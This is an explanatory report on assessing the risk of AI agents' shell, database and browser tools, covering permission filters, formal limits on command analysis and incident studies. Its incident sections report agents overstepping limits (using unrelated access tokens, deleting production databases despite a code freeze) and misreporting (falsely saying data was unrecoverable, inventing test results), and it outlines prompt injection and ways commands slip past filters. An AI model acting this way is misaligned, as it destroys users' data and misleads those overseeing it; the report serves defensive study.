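# Assessing the risk of general-purpose agent tools: shells, databases and browsers

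## Why one agent tool can be both harmless and destructive

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that let it read from or act on systems outside the conversation. Some tools do one job, such as fetching a weather forecast. A general-purpose tool, such as a command shell, a database query tool or a web browser, can do almost anything its account is permitted to do. The same shell can list the files in a folder or erase them. Approving the shell as a tool therefore does little to establish that its use will be safe, because the danger depends on what each call does.

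Developers publish relatively few general-purpose tools but install them often. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public agent tools. Those that open up an unconstrained environment, such as a browser or a machine that runs arbitrary code, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of the downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These usage figures count package downloads, not the calls an agent later makes. The split between general and narrow tools is also rough, since human experts agreed with the automated label only 72% of the time.

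### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop of four steps:

1. The harness, which is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls, sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with a proposed tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user.
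4. The harness returns the result to the model, which proposes another call or finishes its answer.

The documentation for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, shows a typical call to a tool named `get_weather`, whose only argument is a location, New York. A call to a shell tool has the same structure, but its argument is a command, which can be any text the shell accepts.

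*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents misuse filesystems, points out that a coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in one session, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges. Step 3 is the last chance to stop a call. If the call deletes files, they are gone by step 4 unless something has kept a copy.

A command's effect can also depend on earlier commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation describes a shell session that keeps its state between calls, including the working directory. A command to delete the folder `build` therefore deletes whichever `build` is in the directory where earlier commands left the session. A reviewer who sees only the latest command cannot tell which folder that is.

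### Narrow tools and general-purpose tools

Most coding agents have a few built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness's developers wrote these tools, so they know what each one does and can check the path in its argument against a list of permitted folders before it runs. But a shell command starts programs that the developers did not write, and Zhong and colleagues note that the path rules on the built-in tools do not apply to it. The shell may therefore be able to open a folder that the file-reading tool is blocked from opening.

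Database and browser tools have the same property. One SQL query counts the rows of a table and another deletes them, through the same tool and often with the same login. In a browser, one click opens a menu and the next submits a payment, and both calls may contain only a screen position.

A narrow tool can still be dangerous. One of Stein's examples sends cryptocurrency. But a reviewer can tell from the tool's name what kind of effect a call will have, and can read the amount and the recipient from separate labelled fields in the arguments.

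That separation into fields matters for automatic checks too. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides arguments into sensitive ones, which can change who or what a call affects, and ones that only carry content. In an email tool, the recipient and attachment are sensitive, while the subject and body are content. The division works well when a developer declares it in advance. When software had to infer which of 150 arguments from six third-party connectors were sensitive, it missed 25.9% of the sensitive ones. A shell command provides even less structure for making that inference, because the program, its options and its target all arrive in one string.

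### Risk labels that belong to the tool

One remedy is to label each tool with its risk. The Model Context Protocol schema defines four such labels.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false |
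| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

A server, the program that supplies the tools, attaches these hints to a tool's definition. The harness (called a client or host in the protocol's documents) receives them before the model proposes any call, so they must cover the worst possible call to the tool. The correct hints for a shell are that it is not read-only, may be destructive, is not safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These are the same as the defaults, so a correctly labelled shell gives the harness no more information than an unlabelled one. The label is also the same whether a call lists a folder or wipes a disk.

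*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to change the protocol, addresses this problem. It gives the example of a file-management tool that must carry the destructive label even though its read operations are safe, so users face needless confirmation dialogs. Under the proposal, the harness would send the server the intended arguments before the call and get back a label for that particular use. As of April 2026 the proposal was a draft, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed as an open question whether labels should change between calls at all. The idea suits a tool with an `action` field whose value is "read" or "delete", since the server can look up the answer. With a shell, the difficulty moves to the server, which would have to work out what an arbitrary command does.

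The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledge in a blog post that a server can mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Harnesses must therefore treat such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers still see uses for hints, such as skipping a confirmation when a company's own server marks a tool read-only, but guarantees should come from sandboxing or network controls.

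In practice, the labels are often missing. In a random sample from the protocol's official registry, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools carried no hints. Each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Labels that do exist often have no effect. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source harnesses, including software kits developers use to build their own. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because some prompted the user before every ordinary call and the rest ignored the hint. By default, 32 of the 41 had no approval step.

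Yao and colleagues also estimated what would happen if every harness followed the labels and asked the user about any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired 25 applications with a sample of destructive tools, counting a tool as destructive if some call to it could do serious harm. The share of pairs that run with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, a large improvement that requires no new technology. But users would be interrupted more often. Among tools that a rule-based search had flagged and reviewers had then judged not destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users would also get prompts for harmless calls to destructive tools, which are routine when an agent uses a shell. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built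 Claude Code auto mode*, and the company warns that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

### Three questions about a call

Since a tool's name and label reveal so little about its risk, each call has to be assessed on three separate questions: what its arguments are, what effect they would have in that environment, and what the user authorized.

The arguments are the easiest part to inspect because the harness already has them. The environment is everything else present when the call runs: the files on disk, the account's permissions, the installed programs and the state left by earlier calls. Zhong and colleagues describe a developer whose project includes a malicious software package. The agent runs an ordinary build command, and the package's build script reads the user's private login key and alters the shell's configuration. The developer would have typed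 the same command, and an approval prompt would show only that command.

A tool's environment includes the agent's other tools. A tool that searches email looks harmless on its own. But if the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out in the same session, an attacker who controls one of those pages may be able to get private mail sent to an outside address. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session.

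Whether an action is authorized depends on what the user asked for, and the evidence for that is in the conversation. Anthropic applies a strict standard in its instructions to the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions. An action is not authorized merely because it serves the user's goal, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. This strictness makes agents less convenient, since people delegate work to them to avoid spelling out each step. But a looser rule would let the agent treat its own idea of what is helpful as permission.

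An invented example shows that the three questions can have different answers. Software projects commonly have a folder named `build`, which holds files that the compiler generated and can regenerate. Suppose an agent proposes a shell command that deletes `build` and its contents.

Suppose a user writes, "Delete the build folder, I need the space," and the agent issues a command to delete `build`, which contains only generated files. The worst outcome is a few minutes of recompiling. Blocking this command would be an error, and an agent that is often blocked this way is of little use.

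**The folder may be a link to somewhere else.** The user makes the same request and the agent proposes the same command, but months ago somebody replaced the folder with a link, a filesystem entry that points to another location. This link points to a shared drive that holds the only copies of the team's past releases. Whether a deletion removes just the link or follows it depends on the program and its options; suppose that this one follows it. Only an inspection of the disk would reveal the danger. Zhong and colleagues found a real case with a similar structure, in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and the shell treated the character as shorthand for the user's home directory, which the agent then deleted.

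**A folder the user never mentioned.** Here `build` is an ordinary folder again, but the user has written only, "The tests are failing, can you find out why?" The agent reasonably suspects stale generated files and proposes to delete them, as many programmers would. But this user has kept the folder as evidence of an intermittent fault that would be hard to reproduce. Although nothing in the command or on the disk shows this, the conversation shows that the user asked for a diagnosis and gave no permission to delete anything.

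A check based only on the command cannot distinguish the three cases. If it also inspects the disk, it can catch the link but will still allow the deletion that nobody requested. Checking the conversation instead of the disk can catch the unrequested deletion but will miss the link. Real cases are often less clear, because a user's wording may cover a folder in general without showing whether the user knew what was in it.

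### Why an agent proposes a dangerous call

In its March 2026 account of Claude Code, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use. Deleting the build folder during a diagnosis is another example. Such behaviour is hard to spot because it looks like competent problem-solving.

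In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or a link as a folder. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent working on a computing cluster to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The remaining cause is misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

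All four causes can produce the same command, and blocking the command prevents the harm in each case. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, while an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the system refuses the resulting call. Rashidi also found that none of the surveyed work on access control addressed well-intentioned actions that go beyond the request. One of the papers measured such actions, which looked harmless, at rates of up to 17.1%. Access rules typically determine what an account may do, so they would not stop an agent from deleting the build folder when the user wanted only a diagnosis, because the user's account has permission to delete it.

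### The main kinds of check

Developers check general-purpose tools in five main ways, each using different evidence. A command filter applies rules to a command's text alone, then allows the command, denies it or passes it on for a decision. A sandbox limits the files, network and processes that a command can reach, whatever the command's text or the agent's reason for running it. A dry run previews what a call would do without lasting effect, so it can reveal facts about the environment before any damage occurs. A risk classifier is a model that assesses a proposed call and allows or blocks it, and it can use the user's instructions if it has access to them. Human approval leaves the decision to a person, who may know what the user wanted but often sees little more than the command.

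## Formal analysis: what the text of a command can and cannot settle

The usefulness of a command filter depends on how much a command's text reveals about what the command will do.

### How a filter reads a command

Suppose an agent proposes `git status && rm -r build`. The line reports the state of a project and, if that succeeds, deletes the folder `build`. A typical filter handles it in five steps:

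1. It splits the line at `&&` into `git status` and `rm -r build`.
2. It identifies the program in each part: `git`, a version-control tool, and `rm`, which deletes files.
3. It reads the arguments. The word `status` tells `git` only to report, while `-r` tells `rm` to delete a folder with everything in it.
4. It compares each part with its rules. Here an allow rule covers `git status` and no rule covers `rm`.
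5. It combines the results. Since one part has no permission, it refers the whole line to the user or to a model.

If an agent doesn't split a command line into its separate commands, a rule that allows a harmless command could also approve whatever follows it on the same line. According to Anthropic's documentation of its permission rules, Claude Code recognizes seven separators, including the line break, and every part needs permission before the line can run without a prompt. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, splits fewer commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it uses tree-sitter, a library that turns code into a syntax tree showing which words belong to which command, but it splits only chains of plain words joined by four common operators. If a script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one command, so an allow rule for one of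 its parts no longer applies. *Sema Code* (2026), a design for embeddable coding agents, uses a language model to split commands. This may handle unusual syntax better, but it doesn't guarantee that the same text will always split the same way.

Some programs, called wrappers, exist only to run other programs. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs a project's tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers before checking a command against the user's rules, so a rule for `npm test` still applies. It does not remove `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container. Anthropic therefore advises users to write rules that name both the wrapper and the command it runs.

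Arguments need as much care as program names. `find` searches for files, but some of its options delete them or start other programs. Claude Code runs plain searches without asking, but a general allow rule for `find` does not approve those options. Redirection, which sends a program's output to a file, can turn a harmless read into an overwrite. Claude Code checks the destination against its rules for editing files. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, asks the user about redirection by default, even when a rule allows the command itself. To find the files a command touches, Copilot CLI picks out words that look like paths, but GitHub warns that this detection has limits.

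### Rule types and defaults

A prefix rule matches the beginning of a command. Codex compares commands word by word, so a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, also covers `gh pr view 7888`. The rule does not match if the repository option comes before `view`, although the request is the same. A wildcard rule uses a symbol that stands for any text. In Claude Code, `ls *` covers the file-listing program `ls`, while `ls*` also covers a different program, `lsof`. A regular expression is a more general text pattern, such as one that matches `git` followed by `commit` or `push`.

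A filter can use a syntax tree to identify which parts of a command line to compare with these patterns. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, lists syntax-aware permission checks among the recurring design patterns.

Zhong and colleagues compared the shell filters in six widely used harnesses:

| Harness | Built-in rules | Lines of filter code | Rules that users can add |
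|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | about 150 | closed source | wildcard |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | 5,600 | regular expression, but no "ask" rules |
| Codex CLI | 120 | 4,700 | prefix |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | 1,500 | regular expression |
| OpenCode | 10 | 800 | wildcard |
| Cursor | none | none | wildcard, for allowing only |

The number of rules is a poor guide to protection. One broad rule can cover more commands than fifty narrow ones, and a rule may allow a command as easily as forbid it. Protection also depends on what happens when no rule matches. Gemini CLI asks the user by default. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, allows everything by default and then adds exceptions, such as asking before the agent reads `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Adding the same allow rule to both would remove a prompt in Gemini CLI but might change nothing in OpenCode. Docker's agent runtime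 labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, and the session's safety mode determines how it handles calls that match no rule.

Harnesses also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Suppose one rule allows every `git` command and another requires a prompt for `git push`, which uploads changes to a server. Claude Code and Codex prompt, because the stricter rule applies. In Gemini CLI the rule with the higher priority number applies, and an administrator's rules always take precedence over a user's. In OpenCode the last matching rule applies, so the upload runs without a prompt if the general rule comes second. The same rules may therefore have different effects when a team copies them from one harness to another.

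Some commands cannot be fully parsed, and neither Claude Code nor OpenCode approves them automatically. Claude Code asks the user about any such command, and about any command longer than 10,000 characters. OpenCode's built-in scanner returns an error instead of running a command that it cannot safely analyse.

### Effects and rules

A precise definition of "effect" makes it easier to see what these rules leave out. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, provide one as part of a benchmark for agents that do more than the user asked. In slightly simplified notation, an operation *op* is overeager when

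*op* ∉ *A* and ( *W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *D*(*op*) ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ ).

*A* is the set of actions that the user's request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. *W*(*op*) is everything the operation changes in the environment, including files, running processes, network connections and a `git` project's history. *D*(*op*) is everything the operation reads. *R* is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as folders of login keys.

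The part in parentheses defines an effect as an operation that changes something or reads something sensitive. Authorization is a separate condition. Deleting `build` has the same effect whether or not the user asked for it, but it is overeager only if the user did not. An effect need not be harmful. For example, compiling a program also changes files.

The definition also shows why a read-only command is not necessarily safe. The command `cat` displays a file and changes nothing, and Claude Code normally runs it without a permission prompt. But if the file is a private login key, displaying it is a sensitive read, which counts as an effect. Claude Code has a separate setting to restrict reads outside the project's folders.

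Both *W* and *D* depend on the state *s* of the machine when the command *c* runs, but a text rule takes only *c* as input. If *c* is harmless in state *s₁* and destructive in state *s₂*, any rule that gives *c* a single answer will be wrong in one of them. For example, on one machine `rm -r build` may delete only files that the compiler can regenerate, while on another it may delete the team's only copies of past releases. Better parsing cannot help, because the text is the same in both cases.

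### Why text underdetermines effect

Many different commands can have the same effect. A file can be removed with a deletion program, a search tool or a few lines of Python, so a rule that names one program leaves the other methods available. Zhong and colleagues argue that a filter meant to prevent deletion would have to list countless alternatives, because deletion is a change to the filesystem, whatever program causes it.

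One command can also have many effects. A careful parser can detect some of this variation in the arguments, as with the options of `find`. But a program may also follow a configuration file, contact a server or behave differently after an update, and a filter can't detect any of this from the program's name and options.

When a command runs a script, its text shows even less of what will execute. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, `python3 setup.py` runs a file whose contents appear nowhere in the command. An allow rule for such a command also covers later versions of the script. For example, Claude Code can save a rule for `npm test *`, which runs whatever test script the project defines. The agent may later edit that script as part of its work, and the rule will still match.

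The shell replaces variables with their stored values and wildcards with matching filenames only when a command runs. Claude Code prompts the user before running some commands with wildcards, because the command could treat a matching filename as an option that writes or deletes files. It also prompts when a command moves to a different folder and then runs `git`, since `git` may run scripts stored there. For both precautions, someone had to add knowledge of particular programs to the filter.

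Even a path written out in full may be misleading. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the example of a name inside the permitted folder `/repo` that links to payroll data elsewhere. The slides recommend following the link before checking whether the file is inside the permitted folder. This works, but it means inspecting the disk rather than analysing text. It also leaves a check-to-use gap, because the link could change after the check and before the command runs.

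Some tools are designed to predict a script's effects by analysing each program in it. *Caruca* (2025), a paper on shell commands, contrasts two of them. ShellCheck checks a script's syntax for suspicious patterns, including commands that would delete a system directory. Shseer analyses the script symbolically and tracks how each command would change the filesystem, which requires a specification of what must be true before each command runs and what will be true afterwards. Caruca derives such specifications by running commands and recording their system calls and the state of the files before and after. These specifications work well for standard utilities that behave the same way on every machine, but they help less with a script the agent has just written, because nobody has prepared a specification for it.

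### What Rice's theorem proves

Even if a filter received all the missing information, including the contents of every script and the state of the disk, it would still face a limit set by Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem applies to programs in a general-purpose language, such as Python or the shell's scripting language, and to properties of what programs do rather than how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies this to agents, where one such property is whether a program stays within a refund limit.

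The original theorem concerns the result a program returns when it finishes. A program can erase a disk without ever finishing, so Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for every program. Given any program *M*, one can build a new program that first runs *M* without outside effects, then performs a forbidden action if *M* stops. The new program is dangerous exactly when *M* stops, so a perfect danger checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

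*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the more concrete example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which the paper describes as an open problem, states that no such number exists, so the program is safe only if the conjecture is true. Its text is easy to understand, but certifying it as safe would require a proof of the conjecture.

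Amer and colleagues also describe the resulting trade-off between blocking dangerous programs and allowing harmless ones. A check is sound if it allows no dangerous program, and exact if it also allows every harmless one. If the model can produce any text, every sound check on such a property must block infinitely many harmless programs, and any check that allows every harmless program must also allow infinitely many dangerous ones.

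### What the theorem leaves open

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes that if an agent has unrestricted use of a general-purpose language, governing it by analysing its programs attempts what Rice proved impossible. This is correct for a filter that must classify every program correctly, but a filter that can refer unclear cases to a person can be sound as long as it approves only programs it can establish to be safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) likewise finds that an agent inherits the halting problem of its tools, but that a weaker version of the safety question is decidable.

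Pérez-Acle states the condition exactly. Let *P* be all the permitted programs, *O* the ones that the filter is obliged to approve, and *A* the ones that it does approve. The filter meets its obligations and approves nothing forbidden when

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

*A* need not equal *P*. If the obligations are modest, such as approving a few fixed commands that list files or report a project's state, *A* can be a simple list. The Linux kernel takes a similar approach to eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

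This guarantee is harder to obtain for a shell than for a program whose full code is available. `ls` is only a name, and the shell uses a setting called `PATH` to decide which program it refers to. Claude Code prompts the user when a command changes `PATH`, even if the rest of the command is read-only. An allow list of command names is sound only while the names refer to the expected programs and the list excludes their dangerous options.

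Caution also causes unnecessary prompts, and Pérez-Acle measured a version of this problem on very small machine models. The simplest sound rule admitted only models that contained no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, because more of the larger ones contained a forbidden operation that would never run. These models are far simpler than shell commands, so the figures do not predict how often an agent would prompt, but they show that a fixed, cautious rule can approve a smaller share of safe programs as programs become more complex. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn off prompting altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, which leaves them without the filter's protection.

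The theorem also gives no error rate, and "infinitely many" mistakes may be a tiny share of the programs people use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given distribution of outputs, some sound check blocks harmless outputs as rarely as desired, although no single algorithm can construct such checks in general. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while watching 128 steps missed none. Hard cases were rare in this test, but the programs were made of random instructions rather than commands from agents.

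An attacker also chooses commands deliberately, not at random. Amer and colleagues give a formula for the resulting loss. If a share *α* of uses comes from an attacker who gets a dangerous output past the check with probability *σ*, and each success costs at least *λ*, the expected loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. With invented values of 1%, 50% and $10,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, even if the check makes almost no mistakes on ordinary work.

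Some related questions do have exact answers. A checker can determine whether a program does anything forbidden within a time limit by running it for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker that only reads the code cannot be much faster in the worst case, so it has little advantage over running the program in a sandbox. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly while a program runs if the forbidden actions form a definite list and the monitor can see and stop every action. For example, a filesystem monitor can block a write to a protected folder without any analysis of why the program attempted it.

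### Allow rules and deny rules

An allow list that omits a harmless command usually causes an unnecessary prompt, whereas a deny list that omits a dangerous command lets it run if the default is to allow. In a June 2026 study that Rashidi surveyed, between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 public deny lists were incomplete, depending on the kind of gap.

A filter must answer before a command runs, so it cannot use the advantage that Pérez-Acle's results appear to give deny lists. For a rule such as "never erase the disk", a machine can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but no procedure can confirm every safe program. A deny list could therefore be complete in principle, whereas a list of safe programs could not. But there is no limit on how long confirming a violation can take. Finding no violation in the time available shows only that the program has not yet done anything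 forbidden, which is no reason to approve it.

Deny rules remain useful against accidents. The code editor Zed has a short built-in list that blocks recursive deletion of the whole disk, the home directory, the current folder or its parent. It checks both the full command line and each parsed part. Hardly any user wants an agent to run these commands, so the list should cause few needless refusals. The UT Austin slides describe such patterns as guardrails against accidents, which is a reasonable standard to judge them by. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the usual way of invoking a program and is not a security boundary around it.

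One weakness of allow rules is that people write them too broadly. Zhong and colleagues show a session in which Codex, asked to replace one word in one file, offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting the offer would approve that kind of edit for any file. In Codex, an allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so OpenAI tells users to review suggested prefixes carefully. Even a command with a harmless name may need a narrow rule. For example, `git branch` can list a project's branches or, with another option, delete one.

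A sensible arrangement combines a narrow allow list for routine calls, a short deny list to catch accidents, and a prompt for everything else. Its main drawback is the number of prompts, which depends on how much of the agent's work is routine.

### The case for parsing

Parsing is still useful despite these limits. Computers can match text exactly, and Amer and colleagues note that checking for banned phrasings that form a regular language takes a number of steps equal to the length of the text. Such a check adds almost no delay and, unlike a language model, gives the same answer every time. An instruction planted in a web page may persuade the model to propose a bad command, but it cannot change whether a fixed rule allows that command. Anthropic similarly distinguishes instructions to the model, which influence what Claude tries to do, from permission rules, which determine what Claude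 Code lets it do.

People can also inspect and test rules before relying on them. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and the program checks them when it loads the rules file. A separate command reports the decision for any proposed call and the rules that produced it. Teams can keep Claude Code's rules in version control and review changes to them as they would review code. If a rule causes a mistake, someone can find and correct the rule, which is harder to do with a judgment by a person or a model.

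These advantages are greatest for a small set of simple calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research harness that runs 13 such commands without a prompt, including `ls`, `pwd` and `git status`. Its filter also rejects a few destructive commands by default. But the harness does not track which files a shell command changes, so the model has instructions to run `git status` afterwards.

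## Incident reports: what went wrong and which safeguards were in place

Formal results show that command filters must make mistakes, but they don't show which mistakes happen on people's machines or how much damage those mistakes do. Most public evidence of this comes from users who lost something and wrote about it.

### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report problems with a software project. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses, but most involve one of five: Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers left out duplicates and cases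 where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

The study then sorted the reports by the evidence of harm in each. An incident involves confirmed harm (158 reports), an exploit demonstrates a path that an attacker could take (49), and a weakness is a flaw with no demonstrated impact (83). The study's figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, while its figures on causes come from all 290 reports, including flaws that may never have harmed anyone.

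The researchers first read and labelled 100 of the reports themselves, defining the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions as they went. Because the definitions changed during the review, the comparison was not an independent test of accuracy, and small differences between categories deserve little weight.

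### What the agents damaged

Overwriting was the most common harm, accounting for 44% of the reports. Agents replaced source files with placeholder text, emptied files or substituted invented data for real data. Deletion made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. A safeguard that checked only for deletion would have missed most of these cases.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have ordinary reasons to work outside the project, because package managers install into shared folders and many programs keep their settings in the user's home directory. One agent that was installing a tool server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. In most cases, though, the harm stayed inside the project, where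 Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write by default, so a boundary around the project folder would not have prevented it.

Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later and 8% never did. The cases users never noticed typically involved stolen credentials and were found by security researchers, so public reports probably undercount leaks. The agent often failed to warn users. Among reports that record its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results.

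Among incidents where the report shows whether recovery was possible, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%, such as recent work the user had not saved to `git`. Another 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort. Zhong and colleagues address this problem with YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them.

### What caused the failures

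The study traces causes to the model, the harness and the user. The counts overlap, because one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Where it lies | What went wrong | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Model | The call did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| Unfollowed instructions | Model | The user gave an explicit instruction and the model did not follow it | 56 |
| Prompt injection | Model | The model followed instructions planted in content it read | 21 |
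| Rigid policy | Harness | Fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| Shell loophole | Harness | The shell could do what the rules on built-in tools forbade | 77 |
| Effect-blind filter | Harness | The filter judged a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| Sandbox misfit | Harness | The sandbox blocked legitimate work or left accessible files exposed | 41 |
| Auto-approval | User | The user had turned off permission prompts | 80 |
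| Uninformative approval | User | The prompt showed a command but not what it would do | 31 |

These counts add up to 618, or about two causes per report. Causes can combine, as when a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was too strict for the job, nothing else blocked the deletion once it was off, and the agent did something the user did not want.

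Wrong actions take several overlapping forms. In 76 reports the agent pursued a different goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports the agent used a tool incorrectly, including one case in which a quotation-mark error wiped an entire drive. An agent that goes too far exceeds what the user authorized, while a quoting error changes the effect of a call that the user may well have approved.

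Explicit instructions often failed too. Agents ignored them in 38 reports. In 28, the instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. A more obedient model would not solve that problem, because the instruction would no longer be in its input.

The 52 reports of effect-blind filters and the 77 of shell loopholes show that the known limits of text rules, and of path rules on built-in tools, affect real products. The 41 reports of sandbox misfit are harder to interpret because some describe a sandbox that blocked a project build or a test suite. In those cases, the risk arose when users disabled the sandbox.

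Overall, the harness contributed to the incident in 218 reports, the model in 168 and the user's review in 105. People who file GitHub issues about a coding agent are usually asking its developers to fix the software, and vulnerability databases exist to record software flaws. These sources would contain many harness failures even if model mistakes caused most of the damage, so the totals do not show that harnesses are more to blame than models.

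The study covers only files, so it has little information about databases. It also has none about events after March 2026. Four better-known cases help fill those gaps.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code for users. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, he had spent nine days directing the agent as it built a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records.

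Lemkin was relying on his instructions as a safeguard. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded an order to show all proposed changes first. Both instructions were text for the model to read. They made clear that the deletion was not authorized, but no check outside the model compared the agent's call with them before the call ran.

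A second safeguard, Replit's rollback feature, worked better. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described the feature as covering database changes, and Replit did recover the data. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the company's chief executive responded to the deletion. The false statement about recovery could have done a user in Lemkin's position as much harm as the deletion, since someone who believes the data is gone may not try to restore it.

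### PocketOS, April 2026

An agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day. Retellings differ on which credential the agent used, so Crane's account is the best starting point.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send one deletion request, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The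 volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Several safeguards were present, and each had a gap:

- Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules both told the agent not to take destructive steps without a request. As at Replit, only the model could apply them.
- Crane thought of the token as a tool for managing domains, but it also allowed deletion of production storage.
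- Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a user could undo a mistake. Its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them at once.
- The ordinary backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

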